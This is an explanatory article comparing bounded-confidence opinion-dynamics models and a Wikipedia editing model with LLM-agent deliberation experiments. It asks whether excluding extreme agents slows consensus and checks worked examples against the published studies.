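# Does excluding extreme agents slow consensus? Bounded-confidence models compared with groups of LLM agents

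## What is a bounded-confidence model, and what counts as excluding an extreme agent?

Opinion dynamics studies how people's opinions change as they influence one another, and whether a group ends up in agreement, in separate camps, or at one end of the range of opinions. Much of the field uses simulations in which simple programs, called agents, stand in for people. In a bounded-confidence model, an agent responds only to opinions close enough to its own. There are two standard versions, one by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, the other by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) dates both to 2000 and treats them as independent inventions.

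These models can be used to test whether a group agrees sooner when its most extreme members are excluded. A 2016 simulation of Wikipedia editing suggested that temporary bans on extremists mostly delay consensus. How widely that result applies depends on how one defines "extreme", "excluded" and "agreement", and on what the agents are. Researchers now run similar discussions among large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These agents write sentences instead of averaging numbers as the older ones do.

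### Two rules for changing an opinion

An opinion here is a number from 0 to 1. Lorenz's examples are prices, tax rates and economic forecasts, where a compromise in the middle is always possible. The confidence bound ε is the largest difference in opinion at which one agent still influences another. With ε = 0.25, an agent at 0.5 responds only to opinions between 0.25 and 0.75.

In the Hegselmann-Krause model everybody moves at once. Each agent goes to the average of all opinions within ε of its own, its own included:

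xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / |Nᵢ(t)|) · Σ xⱼ(t), with the sum over all agents j in Nᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i at step t, Nᵢ(t) is the set of agents whose opinions lie within ε of it, and |Nᵢ(t)| is their number. For example, suppose ε = 0.25 and four agents start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The agent at 0.1 averages 0.1 and 0.3 and moves to 0.2. The agent at 0.3 averages 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and stays at 0.3. The agent at 0.5 averages 0.3 and 0.5 and moves to 0.4. The agent at 0.9 has no other agent within ε, so it stays at 0.9. At the next step the three lower agents all reach 0.3, and no opinion changes after that.

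In the Deffuant model a random pair meets at each step. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ · [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ · [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If the difference is larger, both keep their opinions. The fraction μ is at most 1/2, and at 1/2 both agents move to the midpoint. With μ = 0.25, agents at 0.3 and 0.5 each move a quarter of the gap and end at 0.35 and 0.45. The two opinions move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the group's average opinion never changes. The Hegselmann-Krause rule can change the average, unless the opinions start out symmetric around their mean.

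Both rules update opinions only by averaging, so an agent's new opinion cannot fall outside the interval between the lowest and highest opinions it can see, including its own (the convex hull of those opinions). An LLM agent, which writes prose, is not bound by this limit.

### Clusters, consensus and the time it takes

In the four-agent example, ε was too small for the group to reach consensus. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result for the Hegselmann-Krause model: opinions stop changing after a finite number of steps, and any two final opinions are either identical or more than ε apart. Agents that share a final opinion form a cluster. Deffuant agents usually approach a similar pattern without fully reaching it.

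The Deffuant model produces roughly 1/(2ε) large clusters, so about five for ε = 0.1 and two for ε = 0.25. In *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012) trace the clusters to an instability near the ends of the opinion range. Agents there have neighbours on one side only, so they drift inwards and form a cluster. Each cluster attracts agents within ε on either side, covering a stretch about 2ε wide, and about 1/(2ε) such stretches fit into the range. Once ε reaches 0.5, an agent in the middle can interact with everyone, and the group reaches consensus.

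In Lorenz's calculations for evenly spread starting opinions, two tiny clusters appear near the ends of the range when ε falls just below 0.5, while nearly everyone else still gathers in the centre. The central cluster splits in two only at about ε = 0.27. Whether the group is in consensus between those two values depends on whether the tiny extreme clusters count. Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues made a choice about whose agreement matters when they left single-agent clusters out of the count in their original simulations.

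The Hegselmann-Krause model produces no such fringe clusters in Lorenz's calculations, and consensus begins at a much smaller ε, about 0.19. *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (Li, 2024) proves that for ε of at least 1/2, consensus becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows. A larger ε usually favors consensus, but not always. Below the threshold, Lorenz found a range of ε that produces two camps and then, at still smaller ε, a range in which consensus returns. A footnote in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example of Hegselmann's in which a slight increase in ε turns a consensus into five clusters.

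Consensus time is the number of steps or rounds until all the agents that count hold the same opinion, or opinions within a stated tolerance. Physics papers call it relaxation time. Convergence time is the number of steps until opinions stop moving, which can happen while the group is still split into two camps. The four agents above, for example, converge in two steps but never reach consensus. Times can be very long near a threshold. When Lorenz ran the Hegselmann-Krause rule on a grid of 1,001 possible opinions, the slowest case took 21,431 steps.

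Step counts in the two models aren't comparable, because a Hegselmann-Krause step updates every agent and a Deffuant step updates at most two. In the Deffuant model, a smaller μ slows the process but leaves fewer agents stuck at the extremes, according to *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026). When agents move in small steps, those with intermediate opinions stay in place long enough to draw distant agents towards the centre. With larger steps, they leave the middle too soon to do this.

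Criteria for consensus vary too. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) sets the threshold at 90 per cent of agents, so a tenth can remain outside. In Török and colleagues' model, agents jointly edit an article and reach consensus once they all find it tolerable, regardless of what they think of one another.

### Extreme agents and stubborn agents

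An extreme agent has an opinion near an end of the range, but it may be willing to change that opinion, as the agent at 0.1 was in the example. A stubborn agent never changes its opinion, whether that opinion is moderate or extreme. Researchers also call stubborn agents committed, closed-minded or zealots, though they don't always use these terms consistently. Starnini and colleagues point out that "zealot" first meant an agent that kept returning to a favourite opinion, and only later one that never changes its opinion.

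Stubborn agents can determine whether consensus is possible. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) analyzes them under plain weighted averaging, without a confidence bound, where a stubborn agent puts all the weight on its own opinion. If there is only one stubborn agent and it influences everyone else, directly or through others, the whole group converges to its opinion. Two stubborn agents with different opinions make consensus impossible, and an ordinary agent that gives both equal weight settles halfway between them. Under bounded confidence, a stubborn agent has less influence because agents whose opinions differ from its own by more than ε ignore it.

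Agents can also be stubborn to different degrees. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which appears often in work on LLM agents, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the others' current opinions and its own initial opinion.

An isolated agent can easily look stubborn in a simulation. The agent at 0.9 in the example stayed there only because no other agent was close enough to influence it. If a fifth agent started at 0.7, the agent at 0.9 would move to 0.8 in the first step.

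### Three ways to exclude an agent

Suspension excludes an agent for a limited time, after which it returns and still has to agree. Removal is permanent, so only the remaining agents have to agree. With filtering, every agent stays but ignores the most extreme opinions it receives. Agents with extreme opinions keep listening and still have to agree.

For example, suppose three agents, A, B and C, start with opinions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Consensus means that all opinions are within 0.01 of each other. Whether ε is 0.35 or 0.45, B is close enough to average its opinion with both of the others, but A and C are too far apart to influence each other directly. If no agent is excluded, the opinions first move to 0.4, 0.533 and 0.65. All three are then within ε of each other, so they reach consensus at 0.528 in the next step.

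If C is excluded, A and B meet at 0.4 immediately. When the exclusion is a two-step suspension, C returns at 0.8, which is 0.4 away from the others, and the group reaches consensus only if ε covers that gap. When the exclusion is a filter, each agent ignores the highest opinion above its own. A and B then never take C's opinion into account, but C still takes theirs into account and closes two thirds of the remaining gap at every step after the first.

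| What happens to C | A and B agree | All three agree, ε = 0.45 | All three agree, ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | step 2 | step 2, at 0.528 | step 2, at 0.528 |
| Removal | step 1 | never, but not required | never, but not required |
| Suspension for two steps | step 1 | step 3, at 0.533 | never |
| Filtering | step 1 | step 4, close to 0.4 | step 4, close to 0.4 |

Every form of exclusion speeds up agreement if only A and B count, but none does if C counts too. Exclusion also changes the final opinion. With filtering, C joins the consensus, but C's starting opinion has no effect on what the consensus opinion is.

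The result also depends on whether the suspended agent can follow the discussion. In the table, C neither speaks nor listens while suspended. If the suspension only silenced C, C would still move towards the others, much as it does under filtering, and the failure at ε = 0.35 would disappear.

### How groups of LLM agents deliberate

An LLM agent is a language model instructed to hold a position, read others' messages and answer in rounds. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple design. Five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?", which the researchers chose because it is fictional and the model has little prior knowledge about it. Each agent receives one of five stances, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and writes an opening message of under 100 words. In each later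 round, it reads the others' messages and writes a new one. The instructions allow it to keep, modify or abandon its stance, so the strongly negative agent is extreme but not stubborn. To imitate the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the researchers keep each agent's first message in its prompt throughout the 20 rounds.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) simulates ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona and a starting stance on subsidies for electric cars. In each round, the agents write statements and then answer a questionnaire. In the basic version, every agent reads every statement. In another, each agent names the peers it takes seriously and reads only their statements. The experimenters never set a confidence bound, so any tendency to ignore distant opinions has to come from the language model.

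To compare such a discussion with the older models, researchers have to turn its text into a number, and there are three common ways to do this. One is to ask the agents for ratings. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues have their agents rate six statements from 1 to 7, three in favour of subsidies and three against, and combine the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. They reverse the ratings for the statements against subsidies, so an agent that answers 6 to everything scores 0. This helps because some LLMs tend to answer "agree" whatever the question, a bias that *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports from earlier work.

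Another way is to read the opinion from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words or digits. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks for the likelihood that a statement is true, as a two-digit percentage, and averages all hundred possible answers, weighted by their probability. If a model puts 60 per cent on "70" and 40 per cent on "80", the average is 74, which is divided by 99 to give an opinion of about 0.75. This avoids the randomness of sampling a single answer, but it requires access to the probabilities. The companies behind the largest models often do not fully provide them, so Dhayalkar uses small models with public weights.

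He and colleagues use a separate program to rate how positive or negative each message sounds. This sentiment score suits a question about Noah's character, where tone and opinion nearly coincide. It would suit the subsidy question less well, since an angry message can argue for the subsidy.

In any experiment with LLM agents, some of the change in opinions may not come from discussion. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated their questionnaire with no messages passing between the agents, the standard deviation of opinions (on a scale from −1 to 1) still fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in the groups running on claude-opus-5. Without such a control, the consensus time in an LLM experiment could reflect the model's own drift.

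The last component is a stopping rule. Some experiments run for a fixed number of rounds and measure the spread of opinions at the end. Dhayalkar places 12 language-model agents in a group for 8 rounds, then simulates 10,000 agents for 30 rounds with a formula fitted to the models' behaviour. A simulated run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of opinions ends below 0.12. This threshold is fairly lenient, because a group would pass even if 2 per cent of its agents sat 0.8 away from an otherwise unanimous majority.

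Other experiments stop when the agents agree. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three agents end their messages with a fixed phrase stating the group's answer, and the group has converged when all three state the same value in the same round. If this doesn't happen within ten rounds, the group is recorded as non-converged. Free-text answers have to be judged for whether they are the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another language model for this, instructed to accept spelling variants and equivalent phrasing but to reject answers that only partly overlap.

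A discussion can end without consensus, so its length does not always measure the time to consensus. The simulated juries in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) stop after three consecutive voting rounds without a changed vote, or at 150 turns, so they can end with a hung jury. Juries running on GPT-4o finished after an average of 44 to 64 turns, compared with 60 to 72 for Llama-4-Scout, because their votes stopped changing earlier. Treating these figures as speed of agreement would rank the two models in the wrong order.

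Stopping rules also determine whose agreement counts, often without any mention of exclusion. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework in which consensus can require 50 per cent of the agents, 66 per cent or all of them. Under unanimity, one stubborn agent can block consensus until the rounds run out, and the framework then uses the first agent's solution. Under the 50 per cent rule, the same agent can keep arguing without delaying consensus, as long as it doesn't persuade any others.

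## Where does the claim that banning extremists delays consensus come from?

The claim comes from a computer model of Wikipedia editing that Török and colleagues built in 2012. Rudas, Surányi and colleagues (2017; preprint 2016), in *Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment*, used the model to test what happens when agents that clash with an article lose a turn at editing it. In most settings the bans delayed agreement, typically by about 10 per cent. Taha Yasseri, who worked on both papers, later condensed the finding in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), which lists as a lesson that banning extreme editors delays consensus. Whether that summary is fair depends on what the ban involved and how agents in this model come to agree.

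### A bounded-confidence model with a shared article

Wikipedia editors who disagree can argue on the article's talk page or change the article. The model includes both. Talking follows the Deffuant rule with a confidence bound of 0.2, and two agents that influence each other both move to the midpoint of their opinions. Talking alone usually leaves one large group near the middle of the opinion range, which the papers call the mainstream, and a small group towards each end, which they call the extremists.

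The article has a position of its own, A, on the same scale from 0 to 1. An agent with opinion x that gets a turn at editing compares the two. If they are further apart than a tolerance εₐ, the agent pulls the article towards itself:

A → A + μₐ · (x − A)

If they are closer than that, the agent leaves the article alone and moves towards it:

x → x + μₐ · (A − x)

A single move closes a fraction μₐ of the gap. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) describes the editing rule as an inverse version of bounded confidence, because agents ignore distant opinions in conversation but edit an article when it is far from their own opinion.

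For example, suppose εₐ = 0.15 and μₐ = 0.7, and an agent at 0.1 finds the article at 0.5. The gap of 0.4 exceeds εₐ, so the agent edits the article, which moves to 0.22. If the agent gets another turn before anyone changes the article back, the gap is only 0.12, so the agent accepts the article and moves to 0.184. The agent changed its opinion only because it had first edited the article. Extremists in this model can otherwise change their opinions only by talking to agents who already hold similar ones, so letting them edit helps the group reach consensus.

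With a fixed set of agents, the process always ends in consensus, which here means that every agent tolerates the article. Török and colleagues prove this by following the agent with the highest opinion. Talking to other agents can only lower that opinion. Eventually, chance gives the agent enough editing turns in a row to bring the article within its tolerance, and on its next turn it moves down towards the article. This narrows the range of opinions, and the same steps can repeat until every agent tolerates the article. Iñiguez and colleagues compare the article to an extra agent that interacts with everyone, and they point to earlier models in which a few very open-minded agents bridged the gaps between the rest.

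### Three regimes of convergence

The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and in a large group it can take extremely long. The time depends heavily on how tolerant the agents are and how far one edit moves the article. Suppose the article is at 0.5 and a quarter of the agents are at 0.1. The table shows how many edits in a row those agents must make before they tolerate the article, and the chance that they get that many turns in a row from the start. The settings are those Török and colleagues use to illustrate their three regimes.

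| Regime | εₐ | μₐ | Edits in a row needed | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: stalemate | 0.075 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 in 65,536 |
| II: oscillation | 0.075 | 0.45 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| III: converging extremes | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 in 4 |

The odds are only rough, because mainstream agents let the article drift a little before they pull it back, but the odds still show why the regimes differ so much in speed.

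In regime I, other agents nearly always undo the extremists' small edits before the article gets close enough to the extremists' views for them to accept it. The article stays near the middle, the extremists keep contesting it, and the time to consensus grows exponentially with the number of agents. Most of Iñiguez and colleagues' runs in this regime were still unfinished after 10,000 steps, with each agent getting an average of one editing turn per step.

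In regime II, edits are large enough to make the middle unstable. The mainstream follows the article towards one end of the range and absorbs some of the extremists there. This leaves the opposite extreme group larger, and once it is more than about 25 per cent larger, it draws the article and the mainstream back. After a few swings, everyone has joined the mainstream. The time to consensus no longer depends on the size of the whole group, but the final opinion lies closer to one end than to the middle.

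In regime III, one edit can be enough to satisfy an extremist. Török and colleagues work out where this begins. Put the article at the edge of what the mainstream tolerates, at 1/2 − εₐ, and let an extremist at 0 edit it. The edit leaves a gap of (1 − μₐ)(1/2 − εₐ), and the extremist tolerates the result if this is no more than εₐ. That gives the condition

μₐ ≥ 1 − εₐ / (1/2 − εₐ)

With εₐ = 0.15, μₐ has to be at least 0.57. Above that value, the article's position jumps around, and the extremists drift inwards in groups until they meet the mainstream. Consensus is usually quick, although Iñiguez and colleagues found that near the border with regime II it can take as long as in regime I.

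A long dispute also requires extremists at both ends. Iñiguez and colleagues note that with only one extreme group, a few edits move the article to a position everyone tolerates, however many agents there are.

### The ban experiment

Rudas and colleagues started with half of the agents in the mainstream, at opinions between 0.45 and 0.55. They put a quarter between 0.05 and 0.15 and the last quarter between 0.85 and 0.95. An agent that changed the article because it could not tolerate it now risked a ban, with a probability equal to the square of the gap:

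p = (A − x)²

A banned agent skipped its next editing turn and then resumed editing, with its opinion unchanged by the ban. During the ban it could still talk to other agents, and the group still needed its agreement to reach consensus.

The researchers expected bans to speed up consensus. When the article and the mainstream come close to one extreme group, the opposite group is furthest from the article and so draws the most bans. With some of that group banned, the swings that bring agents together in regime II should strengthen. In the simulations, however, the time to consensus rose by about 10 per cent in regimes I and II. In regime III, it fell for some of the settings they tried. The increase was largest where consensus was already slow without bans.

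Rudas and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that bans waste turns. If an extremist is at 0.1 and the article is at 0.5, the gap is 0.4 and each edit carries a ban probability of 0.16. If the article stayed there, the agent would lose an average of 0.16 turns for every turn it used, which is 0.16/1.16, or about 14 per cent of its editing turns. Half of the agents are extremists, so the group would lose about 7 per cent of its editing turns, and the same number of edits would take about 7 per cent longer. The article does move, so the true loss varies. Still, lost turns alone would produce a delay not far from the one that Rudas and colleagues report, without any further effect of silencing extremists.

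The delay also depends on how the simulation measures time. It counts a banned agent's empty turn as time passed, which makes sense if each editor works at a fixed pace and nobody edits in the banned editor's place. If it counted only the edits that agents make, much of the 10 per cent delay might disappear.

The rule applies to any agent that edits an article far from its own opinion, not only to extremists. In the earlier example, the agent at 0.1 pulls the article to 0.22. A mainstream agent at 0.5 that then pulls it back has about an 8 per cent chance of a ban, while an agent at 0.9 has a 46 per cent chance. Extremists get more bans because their opinions are usually further from the article, but mainstream agents also lose some turns to bans.

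The 10 per cent figure is fairly uncertain. Consensus times in this model vary so widely between runs that their average means little, so Rudas and colleagues compare the most probable time with and without bans. That measure hardly reflects the rare, very long disputes that might matter most for a ban policy. They also say they leave out regime I because its consensus times are too long to simulate with more than about 100 agents, yet they report the effect of bans there.

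### More extremists, faster consensus

The same paper contains a second result that is easy to confuse with the ban experiment. Rudas and colleagues varied the share of agents that started in the extreme groups, without banning any agents. With one mainstream group in the middle and an extreme group on each side, a larger share of extremists always led to faster consensus, and consensus was fastest when every agent started in an extreme group.

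The reason is again the need for several edits in a row. At the regime II settings, when the article is at 0.5, an extreme group needs three consecutive edits to bring it to a position the group can accept. If extremists make up half of all agents, each extreme group has a quarter of them, and the chance that a particular group gets three editing turns in a row is about 1.6 per cent. If extremists make up 90 per cent, each group has 45 per cent and the chance rises to about 9 per cent. Larger extreme groups therefore get an acceptable article more often and start moving sooner. A large mainstream prolongs the dispute by repeatedly pulling the article back.

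With two mainstream groups at 0.25 and 0.75 and extremists at 0 and 1, the outcome changes abruptly when the extremists' share is about 0.35. Below that share, the two mainstream groups merge first, forming a large block in the middle with a small extreme group on each side, and consensus is slow. Above it, each mainstream group first merges with the extremists on its own side, leaving two groups of similar size that approach each other quickly. The times in the two cases differ by orders of magnitude, far more than the 10 per cent effect of bans. Adding still more extremists beyond the transition slows consensus again, because the merged groups start further apart.

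The researchers also estimated the transition from equations for how fast each group moves. A group's speed depends on how often the article comes within its reach, which depends on the group's size and the number of edits needed. The estimated transition is between 0.37 and 0.43, slightly above the simulated value.

Rudas and colleagues still say that having no extremists would be the best case, and that the trouble starts as soon as there are a few. The time to consensus is therefore shortest with no extremists, jumps when a few appear and falls again when there are many. If that pattern also holds when agents leave for good, removing every extremist would end the dispute, but removing most of them could prolong it. For example, a group in which half the agents are extreme would then reach consensus sooner by leaving them alone than by cutting their share to a fifth.

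However, that inference depends on the model's set-up. In *Modeling the Wikipedia to Understand the Dynamics of Long Disputes and Biased Articles*, Rudas and Török (2018) changed the model so that agents near the ends of the opinion range were less tolerant than those in the middle. Consensus was then slow when extremists made up about 20 to 50 per cent of the group, but could be fast when there were fewer.

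### Suspension compared with replacement

In the model of Rudas and colleagues, a ban is a very mild suspension, and the agent comes back exactly as intolerant as before. Such a ban removes no disagreement, so it could help only by changing the order of edits. The researchers say that real bans may help because banned editors may leave or may return calmer and more constructive, effects the model leaves out. They suggest changing an agent's tolerance after a ban to include this, but they did not run that version.

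Rudas and Török tested the other possibility, that banned editors leave. They compared four policies in groups of 100 agents:

- no bans
- a ban after half of all intolerant edits
- a ban whose probability grows with the square of the agent's dissatisfaction
- the same dissatisfaction-based ban, but with a 50 per cent chance that the banned agent leaves for good and a new agent with a random opinion takes its place

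In most settings the bans slightly lengthened the time to consensus or made no difference, much as in the earlier study. The main exception was a topic on which agents at the ends of the range had almost no tolerance, so only an article at their own position could satisfy them. Most of these groups were still in dispute after 10,000 steps under the three policies without replacement, but every group reached consensus with replacement.

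This is the clearest evidence in the Wikipedia model that suspending extreme agents and replacing them affect consensus differently. A suspended agent that can never accept a compromise blocks consensus again when it returns. Replacing the agent removes that obstacle. The newcomer must also agree, but its random opinion will probably be less extreme than that of the agent it replaces.

Bans sometimes sped up consensus in less hopeless disputes too. When each edit could close only a tenth of the gap between agent and article, consensus was very slow, and the best policy depended on the share of extremists. Averaged over the tolerance settings, banning after half of all intolerant edits worked well when extremists made up less than 30 per cent of the group. Banning no one was best at 30 and 40 per cent. Above 45 per cent, bans with replacement led to the fastest consensus. When edits could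 close half the gap, consensus was fast under every policy and the differences hardly mattered.

The answer therefore depends on how many extremists a real dispute contains, which nobody has measured directly. Iñiguez and colleagues used ban records as a rough substitute. Among English Wikipedia editors with more than 1,000 edits, 17 per cent had been banned at some point, and the figure was about 20 per cent on the Spanish and Portuguese editions. They therefore took 20 per cent extremists as realistic, though this is a loose estimate because editors are banned for many reasons besides extreme opinions. If it is roughly right, the 2016 ban experiment, with half of its agents at the extremes, did not represent a typical dispute. When the follow-up study simulated slow disputes with 20 per cent extremists, one of the suspension policies shortened the time to consensus.

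### What the comparison with Wikipedia confirms

To test the model, Rudas and colleagues compared the distribution of bans per user in their simulations with records from the English, German and Persian Wikipedias. Regime III matched the records well, except for users with exactly one ban. The researchers attributed this exception to vandals, who typically receive a single permanent ban and have no counterpart in the model. More active users had more bans both in the data and in regime III, but the model predicted too many bans for the most active editors, perhaps because real editors learn what gets them banned and the agents don't.

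The match counts in the model's favour because the researchers did not tune the model to obtain it, and they got similar results when they replaced the square in the ban rule with other powers. But it supports only the model's account of who gets banned and how often. Testing the main claim would require comparing the length of similar disputes with and without bans, which the study does not do. The match also raises a problem for the claim, because Regime III, which most resembles Wikipedia, is the one where bans sometimes made consensus faster.

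Rudas and colleagues also compared 13 language editions of Wikipedia and found that those with more talk-page activity relative to article edits had a higher share of reverts, edits that undo earlier ones. In regime III of their model, too, more talking and less editing slowed consensus. They conclude that discussion often fixes editors in opposing positions. But editors also go to talk pages because they are already in a dispute, so disputes could just as well be causing the discussion.

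In earlier papers, Török and colleagues, and then Iñiguez and colleagues, compared the model with the histories of individual articles. They measured conflict with a score that rises whenever two editors revert each other, with more weight for experienced editors. Some articles go through one edit war and then settle down, some alternate between war and peace, and some never stop. The model can produce all three patterns if new agents with random opinions keep replacing old ones. Iñiguez and colleagues also matched the lengths of the peaceful periods, after choosing parameters to suit each case. They concede that the editors' opinions, which the model simulates, are unknown. Rudas and colleagues used a fixed set of agents in their ban experiment, so even this agreement was found with a different version of the model.

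In the model of Rudas and colleagues, excluded agents always come back and never behave differently. Data on real exclusions suggest that this leaves out large effects. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia users after their first temporary block for offences such as edit warring or personal attacks. Within six months, 30 per cent had stopped commenting on talk pages, a third of them during the block itself, and 38.5 per cent had been blocked again, while 47.7 per cent were never blocked again. Many blocked editors thus never return to the argument, and many others return and stay out of trouble. Longer blocks were associated with more departures but not with fewer repeat offences. Some of the users who left would have done so anyway, and the study does not look at whether disputes ended sooner.

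Real blocks are also broader than the simulated ban. In the records that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil collected, the median temporary block lasted one day, during which the user could not edit articles or comment anywhere except on their own talk page. In the model, banned agents keep talking to everyone within their confidence bound. Wikipedia's banning policy also allows narrower bans, such as from one page or topic, and Rudas and Török consider these the closest match to their simulated bans. But they note that such a ban usually means the user may not edit the article in future, which is closer to removal than to one lost turn. Ryan McGrady, who analysed 20 million blocks on the English Wikipedia, reports in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* that blocks now last longer on average, and he sees less effort to rehabilitate new users.

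### How the claim became more general

The original abstract is fairly careful in stating that bans "mostly" hinder consensus because they delay discussion. Later summaries are less careful. In *The interplay between extremism and communication in a collaborative project*, a blog post announcing the paper, Yasseri (2017) wrote that because the model is so simple, its results extend "rather easily" to other large collaborations. Simplicity makes a model easy to apply elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the results will hold there. When Rudas and Török changed only how tolerance varies with opinion and whether banned agents could leave, bans went from a small hindrance to the only route to consensus on some topics.

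The 2024 chapter describes the banned editors as extreme and "inflexible", but in the simulations of Rudas and colleagues, extremists have the same tolerance as everyone else and move as soon as they get an acceptable article. Rudas and Török found that only replacement worked when agents were truly inflexible. The chapter also explains the ban result by saying that extremists act as a catalyst and often speed up consensus. That explanation is an interpretation of the experiment on the share of extremists. For the bans, Rudas and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that banned agents lose turns.

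Yasseri and Menczer (2021), in *Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?*, extend the claim from Wikipedia to social media. They write that excluding extremists hinders consensus, without mentioning that the simulated exclusion lasted one turn, and they criticise social media companies for relying on account bans and content removal. Their main proposal is that platforms should get opposing camps to work on something together. The model supports that part of their argument, since its distant groups would never agree without the article. But by their own account, most social media lack such a common product. A ban there cannot delay consensus in the way Rudas and colleagues describe, because users have no shared article and so no editing turns to lose.

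## Does removing extreme agents slow the plain models, which have no shared article?

In the Wikipedia model, bans probably slowed the group because banned agents lost turns at editing the article. The Hegselmann-Krause model has no article, and every agent moves at every step, so it lacks this source of delay. Removing extreme agents often helps the others agree and can turn a lasting split into a quick consensus, but it can also break up a group that would have agreed. There is no known general rule for predicting which will happen. In *Results on the Hegselmann-Krause Model in Opinion Dynamics*, Wedin describes the question of which starting opinions lead to consensus at all as an open problem.

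The extreme agents considered here are all willing to move. Stubborn ones have quite different effects.

### Six agents, with and without the ends

Six agents start with opinions at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and ε is 0.24, so each agent is at first influenced only by its immediate neighbours. The table compares this group under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with the same group without the agents at 0 and 1.

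| Step | All six agents | Without the two end agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.233, 0.4, 0.6, 0.767, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.433, 0.567, 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.192, 0.261, 0.411, 0.589, 0.739, 0.808 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.288, 0.288, 0.363, 0.637, 0.712, 0.712 | 0.5 for all four |
| 5 | 0.313 for three, 0.687 for three | no change |

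The full group ends in two camps of three. Without the end agents, the other four agree on 0.5 at step 4.

The end agents first keep their neighbours from moving inward. The agent at 0.2 averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so it stays where it is, whereas without the agent at 0 it would move straight to 0.3. Later the end agents pull the middle agents apart. By step 3 the first agent has moved in to 0.192, which is within ε of the third agent, at 0.411. The third agent now averages its own opinion with two others from its half and only one from the other half, so it moves out to 0.363. The fourth agent does the same on the other side. The third and fourth agents were 0.178 apart and are now 0.274 apart, which is more than ε, and no other agents connect the two halves.

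The end agents compromised throughout. They split the group because they came within the confidence bound of the middle agents before the middle agents had come together.

The effect on the two end agents depends on the kind of exclusion. If they are absent for just one step, neither speaking nor listening, their neighbours have moved out of reach, to 0.3 and 0.7, by the time they return. The other four agents still agree on 0.5, while the end agents stay at 0 and 1 forever. If the end agents are only silenced, so that they hear the others but nobody hears them, they follow their neighbours inwards. By step 6 all six opinions lie within 0.01 of one another, whereas without any exclusion the group would have split for good.

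This is only one example, and the result depends on the number of agents. In a very large, evenly spread group, an ε of 0.24 is above the consensus threshold of about 0.19, so nobody would have to leave for the group to reach consensus. The threshold is higher with fewer agents. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* puts it at about 0.25 for 100 agents who can all hear one another.

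Removing extreme agents can also speed up a group that would reach consensus anyway. Wedin works through an example of five agents spaced exactly ε apart, which reach consensus at step 6. Without the two end agents, the remaining three, still ε apart, need only two steps.

There is reason to expect removal to help, though not in every case. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) points out that stretching all opinions and ε by the same factor changes nothing, so what counts is ε divided by the range of opinions. Removing the end agents in the example shrinks the range from 1 to 0.6 and raises this ratio from 0.24 to 0.4, which makes the remaining agents more open-minded relative to their disagreements. But a higher ratio does not always make consensus more likely, so this argument does not rule out harm from removing agents equally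 from both ends of an evenly spread group.

### When removal prevents agreement

The exceptions lie just below the consensus threshold of 0.19, where Lorenz found that consensus can return. It returns at a ratio of about 0.174, and from there down to 0.152 the outcome switches irregularly between consensus and three clusters. *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back"* (Wedin, 2021) restates the pattern in terms of the range of opinions. A very large, evenly spread group agrees if its range is at most 5.23ε, splits into three between 5.23ε and 5.67ε, and agrees again up to 6.84ε. Wedin proved part of this and found the rest by simulation.

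By these figures, removing extreme agents can prevent consensus. With ε = 0.16 and opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the range is 6.25ε and the group agrees, though very slowly. Removing 6 per cent of agents at each end reduces the range to 5.5ε, and the group splits into three. Removing 10 per cent at each end reduces it to 5ε, and the group agrees again. Whether someone concludes that excluding extremists causes polarization or the reverse could therefore depend on which cut they try first.

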